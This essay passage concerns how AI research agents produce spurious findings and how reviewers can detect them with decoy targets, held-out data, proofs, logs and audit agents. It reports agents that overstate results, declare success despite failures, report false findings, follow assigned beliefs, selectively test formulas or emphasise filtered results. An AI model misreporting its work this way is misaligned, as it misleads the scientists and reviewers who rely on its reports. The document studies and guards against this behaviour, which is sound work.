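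Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better on the restaurant data. In 97% of its runs it did not lead with the most statistically compelling result, and its multiplier was 1.00. But it reported false findings in 74% of the simulated trials, so good performance on one task is weak evidence of good performance on another.

### Opposed conclusions and the agentic bootstrap

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) studied how an agent's assigned beliefs affect its conclusions. They chose four disputed questions, including how immigration affects support for welfare and how coffee affects health. They gave each agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a persona (a short statement of belief on one side of the question) and told it to analyse the data rigorously. The agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report.

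Agents tended to reach conclusions that fitted their personas' beliefs. On immigration, agents with opposing personas still disagreed after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. In the logs, the agents' results were nearly identical in the first round and drifted apart as they chose what to try next. Their final choice of what to report widened the gap. For example, two agents obtained nearly the same negative estimate for immigration. One accepted it as a consistent pattern, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and added controls for them.

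Most of the individual analyses passed review. Of 160 reports, 137 (86%) passed an AI review for major methodological errors. Three human experts also reviewed each of 40 reports, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them (78%). The 78% is a rough figure because agreement between the experts was only 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. All the reviewers judged a summary of the chosen analysis without seeing the other 99. Similarly, a physicist who receives only the formula π − 2 and the measured phase doesn't see the other formulas the agent tried.

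The effect of personas may not hold for newer models. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 22 of 37 agents again reported significant results in line with their persona. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, none did. But GPT-6-Luna also reported false findings in 98% of the simulated trials, so newer models may still be biased toward strong results even if an assigned opinion doesn't bias them.

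Miao and colleagues also use agents to measure how unusual a reported result is, in a procedure they call the agentic bootstrap. Agents with opposing and neutral personas analyse the same data, and the researchers keep every analysis in the logs that passes review. A result's m-value is then twice the share of these analyses that are at least as extreme in the same direction:

m = 2 × min(share with a result ≤ t, share with a result ≥ t)

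where t is the reported result. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and asks what other data might have shown, whereas an m-value keeps the data fixed and asks what other analyses might have shown.

On the immigration question, the agents produced 4,392 acceptable analyses for about $100. Miao and colleagues compared them with 897 analyses by human research teams. If the teams had chosen at random from the same range of analyses, 5% of their results would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%, and among the statistically significant results it was 40%, which suggests selective reporting.

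The m-value depends on which agents supply the comparison. Gunsilius and colleagues object that adding a persona with extreme views can make an extreme result look ordinary without any change to the result or the data. A typical result can also have been selected. They calculated an unremarkable m-value of 0.23 for GPT-6-Luna's immigration finding, even though the replays showed clear selection.

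An m-value would be of little use for judging a match with a constant. If an agent tries 1,000 formulas and reports the closest, that formula is by construction the most extreme of the 1,000, whether or not it expresses a law. Logs from many independent runs would be more useful, because they would show roughly which space of formulas the agent searches.

### Overstated results and fluent justifications

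Agents also exaggerate results that they did not pick from a large set. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, used six agents running on 2025 models to carry out four machine-learning projects from first idea to finished paper. Three failed, and a conference for AI-written research accepted the paper from the fourth. The agents repeatedly declared success despite obvious failures. One claimed to have validated its hypothesis by matching an existing method, when its version of that method scored less than 10% of the published result. People had to tone down the claims in the drafts.

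In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), Collins, Grote and colleagues tested how convincingly a model can defend numerology. They put questions about the fine-structure constant to GPT-5.1 and to a version of it that they had given ten fringe papers. Two physicists marked each answer out of ten.

| Question about the constant | GPT-5.1 | Version with fringe papers |
|---|---|---|
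| Can a deeper law explain it? | 6 and 10 | 1 and 1 |
| Does it have a closed mathematical expression? | 7 and 8 | 0 and 0 |
| Can the Madelung constant, from the theory of crystals, express it? | 7 and 8 | 0 and 0 |
| Can it be derived from the optimal packing of objects? | 7 and 8 | 0 and 0 |

GPT-5.1 answered that no valid closed expression for the fine-structure constant exists, only speculative fits without support from physical theory. The other version answered that one does and presented its formulas as "mutually consistent", under headings such as topology and golden-ratio geometry, but the formulas give conflicting values. One gives 136.85 for the inverse of the constant, 0.19 below the measured 137.035999177. Two formulas from another paper give 137.035999037 and 137.035999112, which differ by more than three times the measurement's uncertainty.

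One formula appears as two findings. The first is (2706/43) × π × ln 2, and the second multiplies the same fraction by a Madelung constant. The answer describes the Madelung constant as a sign that the fine-structure constant has a crystal-like origin, but this Madelung constant equals −π ln 2. A physicist could check this in a minute, but team members who were not physicists could not tell the good answers from the bad ones without help.

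Collins and colleagues' results show that a model can easily write a well-organised, confident explanation. When an agent can write one for any formula, a plausible-sounding justification no longer suggests that anyone had a good reason to propose the formula. The results do not show that an ordinary model would endorse spurious formulas unprompted, because Collins and colleagues set out to produce misleading answers.

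### Attempts inherited from training text

An agent may also benefit from attempts that do not appear in its log. Language models learn from text that includes a century of physical numerology. If an agent's first suggestion for the fine-structure constant is Wyler's formula or 4π³ + π² + π, its log shows one attempt, but people found those formulas by trying many others. The published record contains mainly the formulas that matched, so the model would learn them without learning how many others were tried.

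This is an inference, since none of the experiments described here examined how an agent comes up with formulas for constants, but some evidence supports parts of it. In pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents given the data from a famous study of football referees recalled its published findings instead of analysing the data. Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned Card and Krueger in 19% of its sessions with the restaurant data, and in 11% even after the researchers had disguised the variables, places and dates. Trehan and Chopra found that their agents kept returning to software and data formats familiar from training, despite explicit instructions to use others. They also cite the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who observed that published mathematics rarely discusses why an obvious strategy fails. A model trained on such text will have seen few of these failures.

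Recall does not always affect what an agent selects. Disguising the restaurant data only changed Claude Sonnet 5.5's multiplier from 1.00 to 1.01.

The number of inherited attempts could be large. The formula (2706/43) × π × ln 2 gives 137.035999078, which is within 0.0000001 of the measured value but still nearly five standard deviations from it. By the rule for fractions given earlier, a fraction with a denominator of 43 or less has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of matching this closely, so someone who tried 20,000 other combinations in place of π ln 2 could expect to find one such match. An agent that remembered the formula would record only one attempt, and multiplying the odds by that count to correct for repeated tries would leave them at 1 in 20,000.

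Attempts that a model inherits from its training data distort only the corrections that rely on counting attempts. When a model has probably read about a constant, it is therefore safer to base the correction on description length or the size of the formula space than on the number of attempts in the log.

### A formula guessed from three values

Agents can find spurious patterns in exact mathematics too. Towell, in *What Happens When You Let an AI Loose on 1,000 Erdős Problems*, describes a long session in which Claude Opus 4.6 explored questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and related problems. The agent calculated the first three multiplicative Schur numbers, which come from a problem about colouring whole numbers, as 3, 31 and 16,383. It then proposed a general formula:

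MS(k) = 2^((3^k + 1)/2) − 1

The formula gives all three values exactly. Towell told the agent to try to disprove its discoveries, and a second, adversarial agent found four other formulas that fitted the same three values but predicted very different fourth values.

Such rival formulas are easy to construct. The three values are one less than 2², 2⁵ and 2¹⁴, so a formula only has to produce the exponents 2, 5 and 14. The agent's rule gives 41 as the next exponent, while a quadratic through the same three points gives 29. The Catalan numbers, which appear in many counting problems, include 2, 5 and 14 in a row, followed by 42.

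None of these exponents is correct. MS(k) is usually defined as the largest n for which the numbers from 2 to n can be coloured with k colours so that x, y and xy never all have the same colour. Multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents, which connects MS(k) to an older quantity, the ordinary Schur number S(k). S(k) is defined in the same way, but with the numbers from 1 to n and the sum x + y instead of the product.

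With k colours, the powers of 2 from 2¹ to 2^(S(k) + 1) must therefore contain a clash. Every number below 2^(S(k) + 1) has at most S(k) prime factors, counting repeats, and colouring each number according to how many it has avoids any clash. So MS(k) = 2^(S(k) + 1) − 1. The first four Schur numbers are 1, 4, 13 and 44, so MS(4) is 2⁴⁵ − 1, about 16 times the value from the agent's formula.

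## Decoy targets, held-out evidence and derivations

The agent's formula for the multiplicative Schur numbers reproduced all three values the agent had calculated but failed on the fourth. Before reporting a match, a searcher can check for such failures by running the same search on artificial numbers, testing the formula on digits or cases not used in the search, or trying to derive the formula from accepted principles.

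### Decoy targets

A decoy target is an artificial number with no law behind it. The searcher treats decoys exactly like the real target:

1. Fix the formula space, the tolerance, the stopping rule and the score that ranks the matches.
2. Draw n decoys of about the same size as the real target, and give each one the same relative uncertainty.
3. Run the whole search on every decoy and record its best score.
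4. Count the decoys whose best score is at least as good as the real target's. Call this number k.
5. Estimate the p-value as (k + 1)/(n + 1).

If no law underlies the real target, it is effectively another decoy and is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of the target and the n decoys. Its chance of ranking in the top k + 1 places is therefore (k + 1)/(n + 1). The simpler fraction k/n would give a probability of zero whenever no decoy succeeded, which no finite number of decoys can justify.

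For example, among the 484 expressions from the earlier sections, the closest to the CKM phase of 1.147 is 8/7, which is off by 0.36%. If the decoys are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.5 and 1.5, about 22% of them have an expression at least that close. With 99 decoys, k would be about 22 and the p-value about 23%, so the match is unremarkable.

The smallest p-value that n decoys can give is 1/(n + 1), which sets the number that a claim needs.

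| Claimed p-value | Decoys needed if none does as well | Decoys needed if one does as well |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 39 |
| 1% | 99 | 199 |
| 1 in 740 (3σ) | 739 | 1,479 |
| 1 in 3.5 million (5σ) | about 3.5 million | about 7 million |

A searcher who tries 20 real targets and reports the best one needs at least 1,999 decoys to claim significance at the 1% level. The Bonferroni bound lowers the threshold for each target to 0.05%, or 1/2,000, which is the smallest p-value that 1,999 decoys can give. Vanchurin's neighbouring intervals are also decoys. Five of the 300 did as well as the interval around the Weinberg angle, so the p-value is (5 + 1)/(300 + 1), or 2.0%.

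Badly chosen decoys can make a match look better than it is. If the decoys in the example ranged from 0.1 to 100, only about 15% would have a simple formula as close to them as 8/7 is to the phase, because the values of simple formulas are sparser farther from 1.

Decoys can also contain patterns by accident. Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, tested a system that looks for short computer programs that generate sequences of whole numbers. Silva made decoys by shuffling the terms of 321 sequences. The system accepted none of the 201 decoys with a good mixture of values, but it accepted six of the other 120. Nearly all the terms in those six were the same, so a short program could still describe them after shuffling.

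If the system accepts none of 201 decoys, the p-value for one real sequence is 1/202, or 0.5%, but the system's false acceptance rate could still be higher than 0.5%. Silva puts the upper limit on that rate at 1.48% with 95% confidence, because a system with a 1.48% rate would still reject all 201 decoys one time in 20. Bringing the limit below 1% would take 299 decoys with no false acceptances.

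Language-model agents may recall published formulas for 137.035999 but not for a decoy such as 138.204617, which would tend to make the real number look special even if no law lies behind it. A tester can avoid this by defining a formula space that includes the agent's proposal and using an ordinary program to search that space for formulas matching the real target and each decoy.

Even a well-designed decoy test cannot show that a formula is exact. The formula 6π⁵, with a coverage of 1.2%, would have passed a test at the 5% level, but later measurements ruled it out.

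### Planted relations

A search that never reports anything would pass every decoy test, so testers also need planted relations, which are known laws hidden in the data to see whether the search can find them. If a search accepts 80% of planted laws and 1% of decoys, a match multiplies the odds in favour of a law by 80. If it accepts only 5% of planted laws, with the same decoy rate, a match multiplies the odds by 5.

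The agent must not be able to guess the planted law from the wording of the problem. *PHYSGYM* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) contains 97 simulated experiments, each of which follows a known equation. The agent chooses the input values, observes the results and must find the equation within a limited number of trials. An agent that sees the words "length" and "gravity" can recall the textbook formula for a pendulum, so researchers can remove the description of the experiment, then the descriptions of the variables, and finally their names. Some problems also mention quantities that have no effect on the result, and an agent that puts one of these into its formula has found a spurious relation.

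Zhou, Wadekar and Zaldarriaga (2026), in *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations*, tested agents on a law that they could not have read. The law gives the strength with which any number of deep-water waves interact when two of them point the opposite way from the rest. The researchers ran 18 single-agent sessions between 20 and 22 June 2026, before the formula became public on 26 June. Only four sessions found the complete formula, and all four had received a true hint that different polynomials apply in different frequency ranges. Five symbolic regression programs, two of them assisted by language models, failed to find it.

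A failed search by one of these agents for an unknown law of the same difficulty would therefore have been weak evidence that no law exists. Six of the sessions began with a false hint that a single ratio of polynomials would work for all frequencies. Exact calculations contradicted the hint, but some agents kept fitting formulas of that kind.

Publishing a planted law makes it unsuitable for later tests, because agents may have seen the formula in training. Zhou and colleagues ask anyone who repeats the experiment to report whether this may have happened.

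Cost is another limit. The longest successful run by a team of agents in the same study cost about $353, so repeating a run of that size on 99 decoys would cost about $35,000. An enumeration program, by contrast, can calculate its formula values once and compare them with millions of decoys using little computation.

### Held-out evidence

Held-out evidence is digits, measurements or cases that the search had no access to. Silva's system sets aside the last quarter of each sequence, or the last 20 terms if that is more. A program counts as a discovery only if it is shorter than the terms it reproduces and the system predicts every withheld term. The system makes its predictions by a vote among the programs that fit, giving shorter programs more weight.

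Silva proves a bound on the chance of passing by luck. The system fixes its prediction before anyone compares it with the withheld block, so it makes only one guess. If the withheld terms are uniformly random and independent of the terms the system has seen, all 2ᵇ possible values of a b-bit block are equally likely, and the guess is right with probability at most 2⁻ᵇ. For 20 binary terms, the bound is about one in a million.

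In this bound, b is the length of the withheld block, not the length of the program. The bound does not depend on how many programs the system examined, so nobody has to count them.

One of Silva's sequences comes from Rule 30, which updates a row of cells containing 0s and 1s. The successive values of the centre cell look random. Given 375 of these values, the system found a 74.5-bit program that correctly predicted the next 125. The probability of this happening by luck is at most 2⁻¹²⁵. The system recovered programs for 2,383 of 3,914 sequences, many of them duplicates. If every continuation had been random, the expected number of lucky successes would have been below 0.0004. For another 17 sequences, the system found a program shorter than the data but failed to predict the withheld terms.

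#### When the bound fails

The bound fails if the withheld terms are easy to guess. If 99% of a sequence's terms are 0, a program that prints only zeros has an 82% chance of predicting the next 20. Rules 167 and 181 produce a sequence of ones interrupted at times 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The withheld block, from time 375 to time 499, contains no power of two, so a program that printed only ones from time 375 onwards would pass but be wrong at time 512.

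The bound also assumes that the agent submits only one prediction. An agent that can submit r different predictions for the same block has a chance of up to r/2ᵇ of guessing it, so 512 tries give it an even chance on a block of ten bits. Detailed feedback makes guessing much easier. If a tester withholds four decimal digits and reveals only whether the whole answer is right, the agent may need 10,000 tries, but if the tester reveals how many leading digits are right, the agent can find them one at a time in at most 40. The tester should accept only one prediction or use a new block after each failure.

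Submitting many formulas at once has the same effect. If a searcher has 1,000 false formulas that fit the known digits and tests them all on three new digits, about one should pass by chance.

The people who build a search can also leak information into it. Silva developed the system on 14 sequences, and some of them reappeared in the main test, including Rule 30's. For that sequence, the program's short length is separate evidence against a coincidence. There are at most about 2⁷⁴·⁵ programs that short, so the chance that any of them would reproduce 500 random binary terms is at most about 2⁻⁴²⁵.

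#### Constants whose digits are all public

Telling a language-model agent only that the inverse fine-structure constant is about 137.036 does little to hide the remaining digits. They were almost certainly in the model's training data, and an agent with internet access can look them up.

A test can be compromised even when its answers are unpublished. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes First Proof, a set of ten research problems set by mathematicians who had not published their solutions. OpenAI claimed to have solved six correctly. But one of its earlier models had apparently solved some of the problems before the challenge appeared, and at least one prompt suggested which method to use.

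A searcher can calculate unpublished digits for the value of a new series or integral, but measured constants require other approaches. An ordinary enumeration program contains no physics data, so a searcher can give it a shortened value and withhold the remaining digits. This test is fair only if nobody consulted the full value when choosing the list of operations.

Roskies's 1971 search meets this condition because today's extra digits had not yet been measured. Later experiments have reduced the uncertainty by a factor of 10,000, which is equivalent to withholding 13.3 bits. Six formulas fitted the 1971 value, and none of them fits today's. The chance that any of the six would fit today's value by luck was about 6 in 10,000, so a match would have been strong evidence of a law.

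A searcher can also publish a formula now and test it against a later, more precise measurement. Koide's prediction of the tau mass, which had odds of about 1 in 500 of matching by chance, supplied roughly nine bits of evidence. For the CKM phase, a measurement three times as precise as today's would supply only about 1.6 bits, because about a third of the false formulas that fit now would still fit.

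Related quantities can serve as held-out cases if the formula extends to them without new choices. But if their values are also public, an agent may have used them while choosing the formula. If no unused evidence is available, the searcher has to rely on decoys, description length or a derivation.

### A formula that a model guessed and another proved

Gluons carry the strong force that binds quarks together. To predict the outcome of a gluon collision, physicists calculate a number called an amplitude by adding the contributions of many diagrams. The number of diagrams grows faster than exponentially as gluons are added, but the total is sometimes surprisingly simple.

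In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) studied amplitudes in which one gluon spins the opposite way from all the others. Physicists had often presumed that these amplitudes are zero in the simplest approximation, but the usual argument fails when the momenta line up in a particular way. This can happen only with complex momenta or in a mathematical spacetime with two time dimensions, so no collider can test the case directly.

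The human researchers worked out the amplitudes for up to six gluons, and the six-gluon expression has 32 terms. Within one range of momenta, these expressions reduce to short products. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro spotted the pattern and conjectured a formula for any number n of gluons:

A = ½(s₂ + t₂) × ½(s₃ + t₃) × … × ½(sₙ₋₁ + tₙ₋₁)

Each s and t is either +1 or −1. The sign sₘ compares the momenta of neighbouring gluons m and m + 1, while tₘ compares the momentum of gluon 1 with the combined momentum of gluons 2 to m. Each factor is therefore −1, 0 or 1, and so is the amplitude.

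At this stage, the formula was like the agent's guess about the Schur numbers, because it fitted a few worked cases and predicted all the rest. The gluon guess was stronger because each case covered a range of momenta instead of a single number, but the cases up to n = 6 could not establish that the formula held for n = 7.

An internal OpenAI model then proved the formula for every n, after about 12 hours of reasoning according to Anthropic. The proof starts from the Berends–Giele recursion, an established method that builds each amplitude from smaller ones and gives the same result as adding all the diagrams:

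1. The recursion divides the outgoing gluons, in order, into blocks in every possible way. In the chosen range of momenta, every block of two or more gluons contributes zero.
2. Only the division into single gluons remains, so the long sum collapses to one term.
3. That term is a product of factors, each of which equals s when s and t have the same sign and zero when they differ. This is the same as ½(s + t), which gives the formula.

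The researchers checked the formula by hand against the recursion. They also confirmed that it has several other properties an amplitude must have, such as the correct behavior when the energy of one gluon falls to zero. None of these properties is obvious from the formula, so each check could have shown it to be wrong.

*One-Loop N Gluon Amplitudes with Maximal Helicity Violation via Collinear Limits* recounts an earlier example from human physicists in the same field, in which Parke and Taylor guessed a formula for a different set of gluon amplitudes and Berends and Giele later proved it.

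The formula π − 2 for the CKM phase has no counterpart to the recursion, so there is no starting point for a proof. The gluon argument also helped with a related problem. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) uses the same loophole for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity.

### Exact checks and general proofs

Zhou and colleagues also gave a team of three agents a problem with no known answer, about six water waves, three pointing each way. A lead agent assigned tasks to the other two and tested their formulas. In the sixth of eight rounds, the team produced a complete formula, a ratio of polynomials with terms that switch on and off as the frequencies change. The lead agent compared it with a recursion for water waves at 140 points and found no disagreement. The comparison used exact fractions, so it had no rounding error.

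Exact agreement at many points is still not a general proof, as Zhou and colleagues illustrate with the function |x − y|. Wherever x is larger than y, the function equals x − y, so any number of exact checks there will confirm the formula x − y. A single check with y larger than x refutes it. The water-wave formula has hundreds of such regions, and the 140 points fell in only 58 of the 332 that the researchers later found. They then tested the formula in the 328 regions that contain a point where the recursion code works, and it agreed in every one. Human researchers have since verified the formula. The corresponding problem for seven or more waves remains open.

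Exact checks can prove a formula correct when theory limits the possible answers. A nonzero polynomial of degree at most d in one variable has at most d zeros. So if the formula and the true answer are both known to be polynomials of degree at most d, agreement at d + 1 points proves them equal.

The choice of test points matters as much as their number. In the earlier experiment, one agent's formula failed at only six of 233 points. Testing 20 of the 233 at random would have had a 58% chance of missing all six. Another agent made an error in its formula and tested the formula only in regions where the error made no difference. Two teams with a separate checking agent later found the complete law without a hint, which none of the six single agents had managed. The teams also used more computing time, so the experiment does not show how much the separate checker helped.

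Some false rules pass a very long series of exact checks. *Fun With Very Large Numbers* (2011) gives an example involving products of the form sinc(a₁x) · sinc(a₂x) · …, where sinc x is sin x divided by x. The area under such a product from zero to infinity exceeds the sum of its values at x = 1, 2, 3, … by exactly ½, provided that a₁, a₂, … add up to no more than 2π. When these numbers are 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, the difference is exactly ½ for up to 40,249 factors but not for 40,250. With other choices, the first failure comes much later.

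### Identities that are false after billions of digits

Agreement to more digits cannot prove that two numbers are equal either. Borwein and Borwein (1992), in *Strange Series and High Precision Fraud*, list 12 sums and invite the reader to find the five that are exact. The other seven are false, although each agrees with its stated value to at least 30 digits.

One of the false sums adds ⌊n × tanh π⌋/10ⁿ for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number, and gives the total as 1/81. Since tanh π is about 0.9963, n × tanh π rounds down to n − 1 for each of the first 268 terms, and the sum of (n − 1)/10ⁿ over all n is exactly 1/81. At n = 269, n × tanh π is more than 1 below n, so it rounds down to n − 2. An agent that compared only the first 200 digits would find that they all match.

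The most extreme example concerns the square root of π. Add e^(−n²/a²) over all whole numbers n, positive, negative and zero, and divide the total by a. The result is very close to √π, with an error of about 2√π × e^(−π²a²):

| a | Difference from √π |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00018 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 100,000 | beyond the first 42 billion digits |

Bradshaw and Vignat (2023) explain why in *Dubious Identities*. The sum adds the areas of narrow strips under a bell-shaped curve, and the exact area under that curve is √π. Increasing a narrows the strips, but the error never reaches zero.

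A searcher who fitted the first ten digits and then tested the next million would find that they all matched. Silva's bound correctly implies that this agreement is not luck, but the reason for it makes the two numbers only nearly equal.

The number e^(π√163), which is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925, has an explanation of the same kind. Number theorists study a function called j, which takes the exact whole-number value −640,320³ at a point associated with 163. Writing j as a series at that point gives

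e^(π√163) = 640,320³ + 744 − 196,884/e^(π√163) + …

The last term shown is about 7.5 × 10⁻¹³, and the terms after it are far smaller. The theory therefore explains both why the number is close to an integer and how far it misses. (The 196,884 is the number in which McKay saw the first sign of monstrous moonshine.)

The Borweins built another false sum from the cube root of e^(π√163), which is about 640,320.0000000006. Multiplying this root by n and rounding down gives exactly 640,320n until n passes 1.65 billion, so the sum agrees with a whole number to about half a billion digits.

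Calculating digits is still a quick way to refute many false identities. Bradshaw and Vignat prove a formula that gives the sums of 1/n² and 1/n⁴ as a product of matrices. The natural extension to 1/n⁶ is wrong by about 0.44, which even a rough calculation would reveal.

### Derivations built backwards from the answer

A searcher who already knows the answer can construct a derivation to reach it, as Eddington did when he replaced 136 with 137. A derivation may therefore be no better evidence than the match it is supposed to explain.

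Knowing the answer in advance does not weaken a mathematical proof. The gluon formula was conjectured before it was proved, but each step of the proof follows from a recursion that physicists had used since the 1980s, not one chosen to produce the formula.

The objection is much stronger when the author can choose the premises. Suppose a derivation of the CKM phase uses one of eight symmetry groups, one of four ways to normalise a volume, and an optional factor of 2. The author could have reached 64 different answers. If those answers are scattered over a factor of 20, the expected-match formula gives a 62% chance that at least one fits the phase. The derivation would add almost no evidence beyond the numerical match, even if every line of algebra were correct.

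To test a derivation, reviewers can give several agents the premises without the target and see whether they arrive at the same number. They can also give other agents the same premises with a decoy, a false target, and ask them to derive it. If the agents derive the false value as easily as the real one, the premises are too flexible to explain either. None of the studies described here has applied these tests to physical constants.

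## Checks for reviewers and agent designers

A reviewer who receives a formula from a research agent can work through seven questions. Those that take the least effort come first, and a bad answer to an early one can make the rest unnecessary.

1. Which numbers, operations and formula lengths did the agent allow, and did it change them during the search?
2. How many distinct values did it calculate, and for how many targets? The sine of an angle, or a mass at a different energy, counts as a further target.
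3. How close did a formula have to come to count as a match, and was that tolerance at least as large as the measurement error?
4. How many other formulas of the same length or shorter match the target equally well?
5. What did the same search find for decoy targets?
6. What number does the formula predict that the agent could not have used in its search?
7. Which result would refute the formula?

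The reviewer puts the first three answers into the expected-match formula. If chance alone would produce several matches, the reviewer can stop there, because finding one is no evidence of a law. Otherwise, the rivals and decoys show whether the estimate was right, and the last two answers show whether anyone can test the agent's formula further. An agent that would add a correction after any mismatch has no answer to the seventh question.

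Some of these questions have published sources. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI research systems published by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues in August 2026, ends with a checklist for reviewers that includes the number of attempts and the rule for choosing the reported result. The seventh question adapts a rule from *EPOCH* (Guo, Mo and colleagues, 2026), whose agents must name an intended refutation test with every proposal. The decoy question extends Vanchurin's comparison with neighbouring intervals, and Roskies in effect asked the fourth question about Wyler's formula in 1971. The order of the questions and the rule for stopping early do not come from any published proposal.

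### A worked claim

In an invented example, an agent announces a formula that agrees with a dimensionless constant to one part in a million. Its log contains 300 million distinct values, spread evenly over 12 units of natural logarithm, and 19 targets. The example assumes that experimenters know every target to at least eleven digits, which is true of very few real constants.

Each logarithmic unit holds 25 million values, so a window of one part in a million on either side of a target holds 50 of them. Across 19 targets, chance alone should produce about 950 matches. The agent announced one of these, and agreement to within one part in a million gives the reviewer no reason to prefer it to the others.

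The agent then reports that its formula agrees to one part in ten billion. At that tolerance, chance should produce 0.005 matches per target and 0.095 in all, so about 9% of such searches would find at least one chance match. The last column of the table is based on the reviewer's prior probability of 1% that the search contained an exact law for one of the targets.

| Tolerance | Chance matches per target | Chance matches for 19 targets | Probability that a matching formula is exact |
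|---|---|---|---|
| 1 part in a million | 50 | 950 | 0.001% |
| 1 part in 100 million | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.1% |
| 1 part in 10 billion | 0.005 | 0.095 | 10% |
| 1 part in 10 trillion | 0.000005 | 0.000095 | 99% |

Even if no law existed, the closest match in a search this large would typically miss by about one part in a billion. The agent's formula is ten times closer. With a probability of 10%, it merits a held-out test but is not established. The last row shows that if experimenters measured three more digits and the formula matched those too, the probability would rise to 99%. For a reviewer who started at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1%, it would rise to only about 50%.

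A reviewer can use decoys to check the assumption that the values are evenly spread. The reviewer could run 99 mock searches, each with 19 decoys in place of the real targets. If the values are evenly spread, about nine of the searches should contain a match as close as one part in ten billion, which gives a p-value of (9 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 10%. But if all the targets are near 1 and the values follow Odrzywolek's curve, the density there is nearly four times as high. About 30 of the searches would then contain a match that close, and the original match would look much less interesting.

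### When the search log is missing

Without a log, a reviewer should call the match unresolved. The formula may still be true, but nobody can say how surprising the agreement is. The same problem arises in finance, where analysts test trading strategies on past prices and publish the best one. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, point out that investors cannot judge how overfitted a strategy is without knowing how many versions the analyst tried. In lecture slides, Bailey advises trying no more than seven versions on two years of daily prices, and no more than 45 on five years.

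Two recent agent systems apply a similar rule automatically. Guo and colleagues' system marks each check as passed, failed or unresolved, and accepts a result only if every check has passed. *CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that screens an agent's findings from brain scans and withholds any that lack the records needed to check them.

A reviewer can still estimate the size of the search from the formula. If the formula has seven symbols and the agent's language has 20 different symbols, there are 20⁷, or 1.28 billion, sequences of that length. If about a quarter of them are valid and give new values, the space is about as large as the one in the worked claim. The reviewer can then dismiss a match of one part in a million, with or without a log, but can't accept a match of one part in ten billion on this estimate alone, because the agent may also have tried other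 targets, languages and tolerances. A held-out test could still show whether the match is spurious, since its result does not depend on what the agent tried before.

Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that the developers of 83% released their code and 67% disclosed how they selected results, but only 38% released the random seeds or step-by-step records that a reviewer would need to reproduce a run. The 67% figure is less reliable than the 83% figure, because a second reader who classified ten systems from their abstracts agreed with the original classification only 60% of the time on result selection, compared with 90% on released materials.

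In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) asked a language model to detect faults such as selective reporting in the output of AI research systems. The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the finished paper, which is little better than chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require both logs and code.

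### Adversarial experiments and audit agents

Reviewers can also use agents to challenge a claim. In April 2026, Fa and Culjak proposed in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that every claim an agent helps produce from existing data should come with a record of serious attempts to refute it. Authors would submit an analysis that others can run, and reviewers would have an agent try to refute its main conclusion. Claims that survive would be treated as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them.

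Two agents analysed the same American health survey. One had instructions to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no relationship. Both succeeded with defensible methods. The first reported a small effect with a p-value of 0.0006, and the second reported a p-value of 0.855.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The first agent estimated a change of −0.0045 points on the depression scale per unit of vitamin D, which falls within the second agent's 95% interval of −0.0050 to +0.0060. The second agent had chosen an analysis too imprecise to detect the effect the first reported. A reviewer who looked only at whether each result was significant would miss this. An agent told to refute a finding can therefore mislead as easily as one told to confirm it, so a reviewer should ask how likely the refuting agent's test was to detect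 a real effect.

The reviewer's agent can test a formula by searching for rival formulas that are no longer than the original and match equally well, as the adversarial agent did with the Schur numbers. It can also calculate more digits or look for a published measurement that the first agent did not use.

An audit agent compares a report with the record of the work behind it. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă et al., 2026) describes a research system that saves its code, queries and results at every step. Separate audit agents can search these records, rerun an analysis or trace a claim to its source. In one test, the researchers altered 25 of 50 claims taken from a report to exaggerate the results. The best auditor scored 0.965, where 1 means it found every altered claim and raised no false alarms. It scored 0.268 when it had only the report.

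In November 2026, Queen and colleagues reported that scientists working with audit agents found 14 times as many valid errors as scientists who reviewed the work by hand. Each group had four people, and each person had an hour to examine a paper with deliberately inserted errors. Those with audit agents found 3.50 of the inserted errors on average. The manual reviewers averaged 0.25, which means the four of them found one error in total. If they had found two, the ratio would have been seven. Besides having agents, the audit group had access to the full record, which the manual reviewers did not. Queen and colleagues call the study preliminary.

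These errors contradicted the code or the logs. A spurious coincidence usually contradicts neither, so an audit agent that checked only for accuracy would approve it. In a formula search, an audit agent is useful for counting the attempts, which it can do in minutes even when the log runs to millions of lines. The astronomers, economists and biologists who used DiscoveryAgent had reason to want such a count. One biologist found that DiscoveryAgent often ran large numbers of statistical tests and emphasised the results that passed strict filters.

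### Measures for designers

Before the search begins, a designer can take measures that make most of the reviewer's questions easy to answer. The published tests of these measures come from brain imaging, machine learning and similar fields, so their benefit in a search for physical constants is still an inference.

Agents should write every attempt to a log that they cannot edit. In Guo and colleagues' system, each entry includes the score, the resources used and the reason for any rejection, and later steps can only add entries. A formula search only needs to log each version of the program, its settings, the number of distinct values, the closest matches, any abandoned searches and every change of tolerance, rather than 300 million lines.

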